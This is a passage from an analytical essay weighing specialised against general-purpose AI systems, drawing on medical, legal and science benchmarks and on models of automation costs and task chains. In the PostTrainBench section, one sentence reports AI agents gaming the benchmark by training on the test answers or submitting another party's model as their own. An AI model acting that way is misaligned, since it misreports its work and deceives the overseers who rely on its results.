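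The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while Feng's team took its own from OpenEvidence. On these questions, each study favoured the kind of system that physicians had chosen to ask. The source can't explain all of the disagreement, because each study favoured the same kind of system on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark. However, AI models judged the HealthBench answers in one study, and physicians judged them in the other.

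The result for OpenEvidence supports the case for specialised products more than the case for narrow systems. Feng and colleagues attribute it to engineering for a particular group of users, and say that general-purpose models might serve the same purpose with similar engineering.

### Before and after medical training

Specialised and general products also differ in size, age and design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of specialisation. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones, but it did not conclude that medical training is useless, because the models differed in so many other ways. A fairer test is to compare a general model with a version of itself that has had extra medical training.

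These tests have mixed results too. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical versions outperformed the models they came from on most of its datasets. On open-ended tasks, for instance, Baichuan M3 scored 0.568 and the general model Qwen3 scored 0.516. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), an AI judge preferred the medical version of a 7-billion-parameter model 66 per cent of the time, but the same kind of training made a 24-billion-parameter model worse.

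*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It understood medical jargon less well than the original did, and was more overconfident about it. The extra training had made the model rely too heavily on the parts that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge. Although medical training can evidently help, it does not always do so.

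Google's MedGemma, one of the stronger medical models, did better than much larger general-purpose models on tasks involving medical images, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), it averaged 78.5 per cent, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2 per cent. It did particularly well on factual multiple-choice questions, but scored 82 per cent on writing management plans and 88 per cent on answering a series of linked questions, compared with about 96 per cent for leading general-purpose models.

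MedGemma is also only slightly worse than the equivalent general model on non-medical tests. It is therefore still a general-purpose model, further trained on medicine, and its successes are not evidence that a system with only medical knowledge could do the same work.

### Hospital records

Specialised models have a clearer lead in hospital administration. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the Lang1 family of models using records from NYU Langone. They tested models on five tasks, including predicting which patients would return within 30 days and which claims insurers would deny.

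The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returns than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Without further training on the tasks, both specialised and general-purpose models did poorly on four of the five tasks, scoring between 36.6 and 71.7 per cent. After such training, a Lang1 model with a billion parameters scored 3.64 to 6.75 per cent higher than general-purpose models up to 70 times its size that had received the same kind of training.

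Oermann co-wrote both this study and the one in which general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence, so the opposite results probably have more to do with the tasks than with the researchers' preferences. Internet text contains plenty of medical knowledge but very little about which of a hospital's patients come back.

Even Lang1 depended on broad training. Its initial training text contained 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from hospital records and 627 billion from the internet, so about 89 per cent of it was not clinical. Jiang and colleagues also found that training on several of the hospital tasks together improved performance on others.

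*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested models on sorting patients' online requests. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's data, did better than a general-purpose model and a medical model that were both about 70 times larger. The comparison was unequal, as the paper acknowledges, because neither larger model had trained on the hospital's data. But the small model had learned the hospital's own rules for classifying requests, which are not part of general medical knowledge.

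### Law and science

*VLAIR* (October 2025), from the testing company Vals AI, compared three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and human lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Accuracy counted for half of the overall score. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products finished within four points of one another. Alexi, which has an interest in the result, says its product was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 71 per cent for the lawyers, and was 8 per cent more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law.

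A different legal task produced much larger gaps. Afane and Ouyang (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested systems on yes-or-no questions from a survey of laws that attorneys at the US Department of Labor had spent months compiling. The baseline was a standard form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. It had scored 70 per cent. STARA, a tool built for research on statutes, scored 83 per cent. Afane and Ouyang found that many of its apparent errors were omissions by the attorneys, and correcting for these raised its score to 92 per cent.

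Lexis+ AI (64 per cent) and Westlaw AI (58 per cent), both sold for legal work, scored below the baseline. A "legal" label does not guarantee better performance, and buyers would learn more from testing a product on their own work.

General-purpose models have done better than specialised ones in science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests reasoning about real experimental settings, using images and text. The 24 general-purpose models tested averaged 37.3 per cent, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0 per cent. The study does not control for size or training, so the gap may partly reflect the specialised models' smaller budgets. A laboratory choosing between the available models would still do better, on average, with a general one.

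### Economy of Minds

People who use a general-purpose model still have to decide how wide a range of tasks to give it at once. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested the same ten leading models in single domains and in a more general setting that combined several. Most did 10 to 30 per cent worse in the general setting.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) use a market to divide work among agents. Each agent has a condition that activates it, a set of instructions and a fixed bid. At every step, the highest bidder among the active agents acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent therefore profits by leaving the problem in a state from which others can make progress. Agents also pay rent. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and makes modified copies of rich ones.

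In one test, agents answered questions about companies' finances using four research tools. Most agents could use only one tool each. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with access to all four, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, but soon fell back to a single agent and remained at one. The number of agents specialising in company filings and the number specialising in web search each grew to between five and eight. The specialists' instructions had become more focused, while the generalist's had become long and less focused.

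Populations of specialists averaged 52.5 per cent on the financial questions, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent that had all the tools. The advantage was less consistent in mathematics. The best population built on a Llama model scored 57.0 per cent, compared with the single agent's 51.9, but the average population scored 43.9.

The agents all ran on the same general-purpose language model, which did not change during the experiment. Each agent used it narrowly, but they differed only in their instructions and tools, so the web-search agent could have read company filings if it had been set up to do so. The experiment is some evidence that dividing up the work can improve results, but it doesn't show that a model trained only to read company filings could have replaced any of the agents.

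### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models divide up work internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts. A component called a router chooses a few experts to process each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses 8 of 256. The model can therefore store a great deal without using all of it for each token. The router and the experts learn together, so developers don't have to assign experts to subjects.

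Goldfeder and colleagues regard these models as an admission that specialisation works. But an "expert" in such a model need not correspond to a field such as law. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much several models use different experts for different fields. Its "domain isolation" score is 0 if a field uses the same experts in the same proportions as every other field, and 1 if it shares no experts with them. The large Qwen3 model scored 0.56 for legal text and 0.58 for medical text, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.39 and 0.31. Both models share many experts between fields, and DeepSeek-R1 shares more. Wang and colleagues stress that separating the experts is not enough to make a model perform well.

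Mixture-of-experts models support dividing work among different sets of parameters, but not the claim that narrow systems are better. The experts train together, share the rest of the network and usually cannot do anything useful alone, so the customer gets one general-purpose model.

They also pose a problem for the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing. That exception is large because, if routing works well enough, a general system can have the benefits of specialising and keep its breadth.

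### Where each kind of system leads

Specialised systems lead most clearly where the important information is not in public text, such as the shapes of molecules or a single hospital's records. General-purpose models lead on scientific reasoning and open-ended clinical planning, where a problem may draw on several kinds of knowledge. In legal research, the two are nearly tied on ordinary questions, though a well-made specialised tool is ahead on surveys of statutes. For looking up clinical evidence, the two best comparisons disagree. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

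The second premise is therefore true of some valuable tasks, but not of all the tasks that full replacement of labour would require. Restricting the best general-purpose model to one task would not make the premise true, because the model would still be general and only its use would be narrow. To make the model itself narrow, a developer would have to remove its other abilities without making it worse at the task. The medical models that performed worse after specialist training suggest that this is not always easy.

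## The cost of a separate system for every task

The third premise of the sufficiency argument is that building and running a system for each task costs less than the labour it replaces. A specialised system can do its task as well as any general one and still be a bad purchase, because someone has to pay to build it before it does any work. An employer with hundreds of small tasks would have to pay to build hundreds of systems.

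### Fixed and running costs

A specialised system has fixed costs for engineering, training data, training and maintenance, which stay the same however much work it does. Its running costs, mostly for computing, grow with the amount of work. The system pays for itself only if the labour it saves over its lifetime is worth more than these costs combined.

Suppose a person costs $1 for each machine part they inspect, and a vision system costs 10 cents. The system saves 90 cents a part, so if its fixed costs are $900,000, it must inspect a million parts to break even. In general:

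break-even volume = fixed costs ÷ (labour cost per unit − running cost per unit)

A large factory might make a million parts in a few weeks, and a small workshop might never make that many. The workshop can still have a person inspect parts for ten minutes a day, because it already employs that person for other work. A worker is like a general system in that the employer spreads the cost over many tasks.

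### Computer vision in American firms

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the first detailed estimate of how often specialised AI would pass this test. It focuses on computer vision, software that interprets images, because the costs of computer vision were relatively well understood.

They started with a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and picked out 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as checking products for damage. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be. They used the answers to estimate the cost of adapting an existing vision model to the same standard and running it for five years, then compared this with what firms pay workers for time spent on the task.

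Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6 per cent of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so a system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The paper puts the engineering for a typical system at $1,765,000, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. At its discount rate of 5 per cent, the system would cost about $2.9 million over five years and save about $64,000. A bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to cover the engineering and maintenance alone.

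Svanberg and colleagues assume computing costs of only about 40 cents for each hour of human work replaced, so whether automation is profitable depends almost entirely on whether a firm has enough of the task to justify the fixed costs. Most firms do not have enough. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 per cent of pay in US businesses outside farming, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23 per cent of that, or 0.4 per cent of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

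The engineering figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Svanberg and colleagues took it from a single earlier project, which was not about vision, and applied it to every task. But the general result does not depend much on it. When they varied their cost assumptions one at a time, the share of tasks worth automating never rose above 33 per cent. Even in a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49 per cent. Many tasks take up a small part of a few people's time, so even a cheap system costs more than it saves.

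Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* predicts that firms will first automate the tasks where automation already pays, and that progress will then slow until costs fall a lot or someone finds a new business model.

### Paying for part of a task

A firm can also buy a less accurate system and have people do what the system cannot. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, adds this option. Firms in its model choose how accurate a system to buy, and the price rises steeply as accuracy approaches the level the job requires.

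Li and colleagues work out how much labour an imperfect system saves by measuring how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a photograph could show any of 512 equally likely species, which is nine bits of uncertainty. A system that narrows the choice to eight species leaves three bits. If the job requires a definite answer, the system has done two-thirds of the work, and a zoologist does the rest.

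The last part of a task tends to be the most expensive to automate. For a yes-or-no judgement, a small training effort replaces about 80 per cent of the labour. Using four times the data and a model twenty times the size raises this only to 91 per cent. When the system has to choose among 500 categories, the smaller effort replaces 35 per cent of the labour and the larger one 75 per cent.

Li and colleagues find that if every firm has to build its own systems, automating 10.8 per cent of the pay for visual work is cost-effective. Of this, 2.4 percentage points come from full automation and 8.4 from partial automation. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing, so almost all the savings would come from a few very large firms. If all the firms in an industry could share a system, that share would rise to 96.7 per cent, and if the whole economy could, it would reach 99.6 per cent.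 Even then, the work done by vision systems would make up less than 4 per cent of all US pay.

The two studies measure tasks and costs differently, so the difference between the earlier study's 23 per cent and the later 10.8 per cent is not evidence that automation has become less attractive. In both, the third premise is false for most visual work when each firm builds its own system, and true for most of it when firms share systems. Both studies compare specialised systems only with people, not with a general system that could do many of the tasks.

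### An organisation with 1,000 tasks

In a hypothetical organisation with 1,000 tasks, the most valuable task is worth $1,000,000 a year in labour, the second $500,000, the third about $333,000, and task number *i* $1,000,000/*i*. Together, the tasks are worth about $7.49 million a year.

A specialised system costs $100,000 a year for each task, including its share of the fixed costs. The tenth most valuable task is worth $100,000, so specialised systems cover their costs on ten tasks, which make up about 39 per cent of the total value. Adapting a shared general model to a task costs $2,000 a year. The 500th most valuable task is worth $2,000, so adapting the model covers its cost on 500 tasks, which make up about 91 per cent of the total value.

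The organisation spends $1 million a year on either ten specialists or 500 adaptations of a general model. Net of that spending, it gains $1.93 million from the specialists and $5.79 million from the general model. The difference, about $3.86 million, is the most it should pay each year for the general model itself. Developing a leading general-purpose model costs far more than that, so the organisation should rent one from a developer with many customers rather than develop its own.

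The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both kinds of system do every task equally well.
- The value of one task does not depend on who or what does the others, which is the subject of the next premise.
- Every specialist costs the same, and so does every adaptation.
- A few tasks are very valuable and a great many are worth little.

The general model would keep most of its lead even if the assumption about quality were relaxed. If it captured only 90 per cent of each task's value, its lead would fall from $3.86 million to about $3.19 million. An organisation that already had the general model would then gain only $2,000 by building a specialist for the most valuable task, and it would not be worth building any others.

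How the value is spread across tasks matters more, and a general model saves the most money when there are many small tasks. If the same $7.49 million came from just ten equally valuable tasks, both approaches would cover all ten, and the general model's advantage would be only $980,000.

The lead also shrinks if specialists become cheap:

| Yearly cost of each specialist | Tasks worth a specialist | Share of value reached | General model's lead, before its own cost |
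|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 39% | $3.86 million |
| $10,000 | 100 | 69% | $1.61 million |
| $2,000 | 500 | 91% | none |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | −$0.69 million |

Each time the cost of a specialist halves, the general model's advantage shrinks by about $0.7 million. Svanberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, where each cut in costs by a given percentage adds the same amount to the share of work worth automating. Defenders of specialised systems have three reasons to think these systems cost less than the illustration assumes, or soon will.

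### Small models are cheaper to run

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions, often sends the model the same few kinds of request repeatedly. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that small models can handle most of these requests. It estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that specialising the smaller model takes only a few hours on a graphics processor.

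In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to extract from radiologists' reports whether a bleed in the brain was recent or old. They used GPT-4o to label 2,000 reports, then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on them that could run on the hospital's own hardware. On 100 test reports, the smaller model did about as well as GPT-4o. Labelling and training cost about $6. Each report then cost $0.00016 to process, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o, so the smaller model would pay for itself over three years at about 900 reports a year.

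The ratio is impressive, but a hospital with 10,000 reports a year would save only about $22 a year. The $6 leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system, including the three radiologists who labelled the test reports. It also covers the graphics processor only for the minutes spent on this task. The processor costs $8,000, which would pay for GPT-4o to read 3.3 million reports. Mansuri and colleagues have better reasons for preferring the small model, such as keeping patients' data inside the hospital.

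Other estimates show the same dependence on volume. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 10,000 diagnostic cases a year at $72 with a small medical model and $110 to $128 with leading general-purpose ones. The small model therefore saves at most $56 a year, too little to justify hiring an engineer. At 10,000 evaluations a day, *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) reports savings of $3,480 a month compared with GPT-4o, or about $42,000 a year. That is a worthwhile saving, but only about a third of what Svanberg and colleagues allow for a year's maintenance in their bare-bones case.

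Small models are also less suited to some kinds of work. *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuned small models matched large ones on four of six tasks, but not on step-by-step reasoning or writing code. When a cheap model fails, somebody has to pay for another attempt. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, therefore compare models by the cost of each completed task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, a task of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *N*, and the expected cost of a success is:

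cost of one attempt ÷ *p*^*N*

In an example from Siraj and Barbati, a small model gets 95 per cent of steps right and a large one 99 per cent, but the small one uses a tenth of the energy per attempt. On a task of 20 steps, the small model needs 2.8 attempts on average and the large one 1.2, so the small model's energy advantage falls from ten times to about four. By 56 steps it has disappeared. Siraj and Barbati also measured energy use in a pilot with 15 models. At 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used a tenth as much energy per completed task as a 27-billion-parameter one. At 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used almost four times as much as an 8-billion-parameter one. A low price per request can therefore be misleading, although specialised training can make a small model more reliable, so that it keeps its advantage on longer tasks.

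Running many separate models also adds cost, because each one needs computing capacity even when few people are using it. A processor that is busy for 5 per cent of the day costs 20 times as much per request as one that is always busy, enough to cancel most of the savings from a smaller model. The NVIDIA paper acknowledges that it is harder to keep a specialist model's hardware busy, and says that "the jury is still out" on whether large shared models will be cheaper overall.

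*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes this problem at T-Tech, where each team had chosen its own language model. The growing number of models divided up a limited pool of processors and raised the price of using them. The company trained a single 32-billion-parameter model to replace many of the others. Six months later, it was handling half of all requests, or 116 million a month, from more than 200 applications. It also did better on the company's own tests than a model about seven times its size. A small model need not be specialised, since T-Tech saved money with a fairly small one that was still broad enough to share.

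### One vendor can serve many firms

Firms with the same task can share the cost of a specialist system instead of each building their own. If 50 firms have the same task, a vendor could build one system for $100,000 and charge each firm $2,000, which would eliminate the general model's advantage in the illustration. Waymo similarly spreads the cost of its driving software over thousands of cars.

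Estimates for computer vision strongly support this reply. Svanberg and colleagues found that the share of visual work worth automating would rise from 23 to 88 per cent if one system could do each task for the whole country. Li and colleagues found that sharing systems within an industry was enough to bring that share close to 97 per cent. The main barrier to specialised vision systems is therefore the small size of firms rather than the systems' total cost.

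Both figures assume that every firm with the task would use the shared system. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding cancer in ultrasound scans, even if a government database lists both as one task. Firms may refuse to share the data a vendor needs, and the vendor has to persuade them to buy the system. In a simulation where the reach of shared systems grew by 5 per cent a year, the full benefit took decades to achieve.

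One manufacturer wanted to identify, from a photograph, which of its parts a customer had broken. No other firm makes those parts, so no other firm would share the cost of the system. Svanberg and colleagues studied this case and argue from it that general-purpose models will not replace specialised ones, because the developers of general-purpose models will never see enough photographs of the parts. But the manufacturer could give a general-purpose model its catalogue along with the photograph, which is a cheap way to adapt the model.

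Developers of general-purpose models also share their costs among many customers, and they need fewer sales to do it. A vendor of specialized systems has to make a separate sale for each task, while one contract for a general-purpose model can cover them all. Sharing costs therefore helps specialized systems most with tasks that are large and much the same everywhere, such as driving or looking up medical evidence.

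### AI can build specialised systems

Most of the cost in the bakery example was for engineers, and AI can now do some of their work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could specialise a language model without human help. Each agent received one test and a base model to prepare for it. A base model has learned from a large amount of text but has had no further training. The agent had ten hours on a single processor, at a cost of up to about $30. In one run, an agent found training data online, recovered from a training attempt that ran out of time, and raised a model's score at writing Python functions from 0 to 37 per cent.

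The agents did best at function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program. One agent got Google's Gemma 3 model to score 89 per cent on a test of this skill, while Google's own general-purpose version scored 67 per cent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent on the same test across four models, compared with 85 per cent for the developers' versions.

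On the other six tests, which included mathematics, science and health advice, the developers' general-purpose versions still scored higher on average than any agent's specialists. This is surprising, because each specialist had to prepare for only one test. However, the developers had used far more computing, and the agents are improving quickly. Their best overall score rose from 23 per cent in March to 39 per cent in November, compared with 51 per cent for the developers' versions.

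These results make it plausible that specialist systems will become very cheap where success is easy to measure. People will still have to check them, since Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test answers or submitting a model someone else had trained. The low price also depends on two general systems, the agent that does the engineering and the broadly trained model it starts from, so customers who used only narrow systems would still be paying indirectly for general ones.

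The same agents can also make general-purpose models cheaper to adapt. If AI cut both costs in the illustration by 90%, a specialist would cost $10,000 and an adaptation $200. Building a specialist would then be worthwhile for 100 tasks, and adapting the general model would be worthwhile for all 1,000. The general model's net gain would still be about $3.1 million larger. AI engineering favours specialists only if it lowers the cost of building them by more than the cost of adapting a general model.

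### Generality as a way to save money

The third premise is true of tasks that are very valuable or that many firms share, but often false of tasks that are small, specific to one employer or short-lived. At T-Tech, for example, teams created and retired many applications before any had enough users for a reliable test. If no general system is available, people will usually keep doing such tasks, because an employer can add ten minutes of checking to somebody's day without building anything.

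Yet none of these tasks requires a general model. In the illustration, engineers could build a specialist for the 500th task, and by assumption it would do the task as well as the general model. The organisation would not buy the specialist, because it would be spending $100,000 a year to save $2,000. This objection therefore depends on the price of specialists, and it would no longer hold if that price fell far enough.

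## Whether tasks done separately add up to a job

The fourth premise of the sufficiency argument is that tasks done separately add up to the work. The cost illustration depended on this premise, since each of the 1,000 tasks had a fixed value no matter who did the other 999. That is reasonable for sorting letters but less so for catering a wedding, where excellent food is worth very little to the couple if it arrives a day late.

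Tasks done separately may fail to add up to a job for two reasons. The tasks may be complementary, so that doing one badly lowers the value of the others. Splitting the job may also lose information that one worker would have carried from task to task, such as the reason for an odd figure in a spreadsheet. The first problem affects any worker, including a general AI system, so only the second is a reason to prefer one broad system to several narrow ones.

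### When task qualities multiply

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin most of the product's value. The model is named after the O-rings in the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because these rubber seals malfunctioned in the cold.

Kremer defines a worker's quality at a task as the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after the worker has done it. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of making the product worthless, or a small flaw that always takes 5 per cent off the price. Leaving out equipment and the number of workers, the value of the output is

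value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × (value if every task goes perfectly)

where each q is the quality of one task. If a job has ten tasks and machines do nine perfectly and the tenth at 0.3, the output is worth 0.3 of its full value. The average quality is 0.93, which would suggest that the machines were nearly ready to take over.

Small flaws also cost more than they seem to. Suppose a product is worth $1,000 when all ten tasks are done perfectly, and people do each task at a quality of 0.99. A narrow system then takes over one task at a quality of 0.95. If the values of the tasks simply added up, each would be worth $100 and the lower quality would cost $4. Because the qualities multiply, it costs about $37, which could easily be more than the system saves in wages.

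In this model, an employer cannot make up for low quality with quantity. In Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs do not replace one good one. Running a mediocre program twice doesn't help either, unless somebody can tell which result is better. Checking between stages helps because it stops people from wasting further work on a spoiled product. In another of Kremer's examples, Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if an assistant's work on the rest of the figure was acceptable.

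Many jobs are less fragile than this. A library assistant who is curt on the telephone can still shelve books correctly. Kremer's evidence is also indirect. For instance, his model would explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at high-street banks, since firms with good workers in other roles lose the most from a bad one. But he grants that each such pattern could have several causes.

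Even where the model fits perfectly, the work may not need a general system, because ten narrow systems that each did one task perfectly would produce the full value. But under the model, the share of tasks that machines can do is not a valid measure of progress.

### What workers do with the time they save

Workers can respond to automation by spending longer on the tasks that remain. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this response to Kremer's model. Suppose a worker has one day for two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. The best plan is to split the day evenly, which gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

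Now a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of 0.4, worse than the worker did. The worker spends the whole day on the other task and does it perfectly. Output is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, or 60 per cent more than before. Leaving aside its cost, the machine would be worth having at any quality above 0.25. A narrow system can therefore be useful even if it does its task worse than the person who did it before.

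In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so comparing workers with machines one task at a time gives an incomplete answer. Firms may have to adopt machines for several tasks at once, so automation can come in jumps even if the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complementary, the usual "exposure" indices, which add up how much of a job AI could affect task by task, overstate how many workers it will displace.

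The worker's position changes if a machine becomes available for the second task too. Two machines with a quality of 0.4 would produce only 0.16, so keeping the worker on one task adds 0.24. If both machines reach 0.9, they produce 0.81 without the worker and 0.9 with the worker on one task, so the worker adds only 0.09. Gans says in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict.

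A firm's reason to automate a task also depends on how many other tasks in the job still need a person. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a firm that would have to spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm must keep paying a salary, but if this is the last task left, automating it saves the whole salary, so the firm has a much stronger reason to invest. One reader of the essay concluded that workers in jobs with many tasks will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

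The essay's example of a job with few tasks is long-haul trucking. Most of the work is driving safely from one place to another, and other people usually load and unload the truck. The fourth premise is easy to satisfy here because a system that could drive any truck on any long-haul route would do nearly the whole job. A management consultant, by contrast, researches, analyses data, prepares slides, and advises and reassures clients, so a system that only prepared slides would not replace the consultant.

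### Chains of steps

Splitting a job among people and machines takes time, because someone has to check each machine's work before passing it on. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects what firms automate. In the paper's model, work is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, the person checks only the last result.

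A data scientist, for example, might choose a business question, then ask AI to find the data, analyse them and draft a report. The data scientist reads the draft but never looks at the intermediate results, and later presents the findings in person.

If the AI fails, it tries again, and the person has to check again. The expected checking time for a chain is

time for one check ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

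where each q is now the AI's chance of getting one step right. Suppose there are three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and the AI gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. Checking after every step takes about 33 minutes on average, while checking once at the end takes about 14. If the AI gets each step right only half the time, the chain is slower, at 80 minutes compared with 60. Chains therefore save time only when the AI is fairly reliable.

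A firm may even give AI a step that a person does better. In one example from Demirer and colleagues, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30 per cent of the time, and a person would do that step in less time. If the firm picks the faster option for each step separately, the work takes 35.4 units of time. If it gives all three steps to AI, the work takes 15.6, because handing the middle step to a person would break the chain and add a check that is itself slow.

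The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues arrange the same four steps, two easy for AI and two hard, in different orders. The firm uses no AI when easy and hard steps alternate, but automates the two easy steps as a chain when they are next to each other.

These results are based on the optimistic assumption that a final check catches every earlier mistake and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. A person reading a polished report may not notice that the AI left out a month of sales.

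Demirer and colleagues then looked for chains in records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, matched to tasks in the US government's database of occupations. The database doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they had a language model work it out. Runs of consecutive AI steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps, but longer than in a typical random shuffle of the same tasks. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations, they found that a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI for each immediate neighbour that did. Tasks two places away made no clear difference.

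They also tested whether AI is used less when the tasks it can help with are scattered among other tasks. They found no detectable effect in the occupations, but they did find one in 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded. All these findings are associations. Neighbouring tasks may involve AI for a shared reason, such as a manager who likes it, and the records do not show whether anybody checked the intermediate results.

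*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely the share prices of American firms moved with the weekly use of AI agents. Firms one standard deviation more exposed by this measure had 2.11 per cent lower growth in job postings over the next six months, with the fall concentrated in junior jobs. Once the study controlled for exposure to agents, exposure to AI use in general predicted nothing. This is what one would expect if AI replaces labour mainly by linking steps together, as agents do, although share prices are an indirect measure of how a firm uses AI.

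### Why neighbouring steps can favour a broader system

Three narrow systems could complete a chain of tasks together, with one finding the data, one analysing them and one writing the report, as long as each could use the previous one's output without a person in between. If they were more reliable than a general-purpose model, their work would need less checking.

The difficulty is that information can get lost between tasks. Suppose the system that finds the data leaves out March because a shop was closed for repairs. A separate system that writes the report receives a table with a gap and describes a collapse in sales. A single system that did both steps could still have the reason for the gap in its working memory. The designers of the narrow systems could add a column for notes, but they would have to anticipate the need for it, and the system that writes the report would have to understand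 notes about things like burst pipes and bank holidays.

Splitting a job into separate tasks also causes problems for people. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that firms bundle tasks into jobs partly because otherwise each new worker must reconstruct what earlier workers did. But in a broad job, a highly paid skilled worker spends time on easy tasks. In the model, automating a task splits the job if the machine has standardised interfaces. If operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context, the job can instead become broader.

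This gives us a practical way to test the fourth premise. Narrow systems can share a job when information passes between tasks in a standard form, such as a scanned postcode or a blood test result. Where each task depends on loosely recorded facts about earlier tasks, a broader system has an advantage even if it is no better at any single task.

### Radiology

Radiology is a hard case for anyone who expects narrow systems to replace whole jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them at reading images within five years, or perhaps ten. Reading images is a well-defined task with plenty of data, and developers have built many systems for it. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* counts more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

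Many AI tools for reading medical scans look for a single kind of finding, such as a bleed in the brain or a broken wrist. An excellent fracture detector may still miss a suspicious shadow on the lung in the same image. Reading a scan can also depend on facts about the patient that the scan doesn't show, because a mark that would worry a radiologist in one patient may be a scar from an earlier operation in another. A developer can supply some of these facts from the medical record, but then the system has to interpret the record as well as the image.

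Radiologists also do work other than reading images, such as discussing cases with other doctors and combining several kinds of evidence into one diagnosis. A surgeon who asks whether to operate on a shadow wants an answer that considers the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes. The essay says the tools are helping radiologists by handling routine patterns, which leaves more time for complex cases and patients. The same happens in the two-task example, where a machine lets the worker concentrate.

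Gans expects hospitals to redesign the job as narrow AI systems take over more of the reading. Someone has to check that the systems still work properly. A hospital could add this to the radiologist's consulting work, or it could employ a senior clinician to consult and a specialist to oversee the systems.

The number of radiologists employed depends partly on demand for scans, so it would not show how much of the job the systems can do. Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists who spend half their time reading images. If machines do all the reading and the number of scans stays the same, the hospital needs five radiologists. If faster and cheaper scans lead doctors to order twice as many, the radiologists' other work doubles and the hospital still needs ten.

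So far, radiology gives more support to the claim that narrow systems can be very valuable than to the claim that they can replace whole jobs. Hospitals have kept people to do the rest of the job, but they already employed people, so this doesn't prove that the rest requires a general system.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

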